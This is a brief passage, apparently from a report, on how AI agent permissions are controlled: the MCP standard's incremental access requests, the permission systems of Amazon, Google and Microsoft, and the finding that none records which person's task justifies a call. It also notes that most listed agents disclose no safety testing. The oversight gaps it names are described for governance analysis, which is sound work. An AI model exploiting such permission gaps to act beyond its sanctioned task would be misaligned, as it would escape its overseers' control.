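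The July 2026 version of the MCP standard lets an agent start with narrow access and request more when an operation requires it. Surapani and colleagues found no evidence of how widely companies use this feature. Cloud vendors offer coarser controls. Amazon's Bedrock runs an agent under a role with listed permissions and checks every call against them. Google can tie a separate credential to each tool, and Microsoft assigns roles. According to Surapani and colleagues, none of the three records which person's task justifies a call.

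Administrators can use these controls to enforce the result of a review, much as they can disable Claude Code's least restricted modes. But the controls only check whether a call has permission, not whether anyone tested the agent with that permission. Customers may also have little evidence from vendors. Huang cites an index of 30 leading agents, of which 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.
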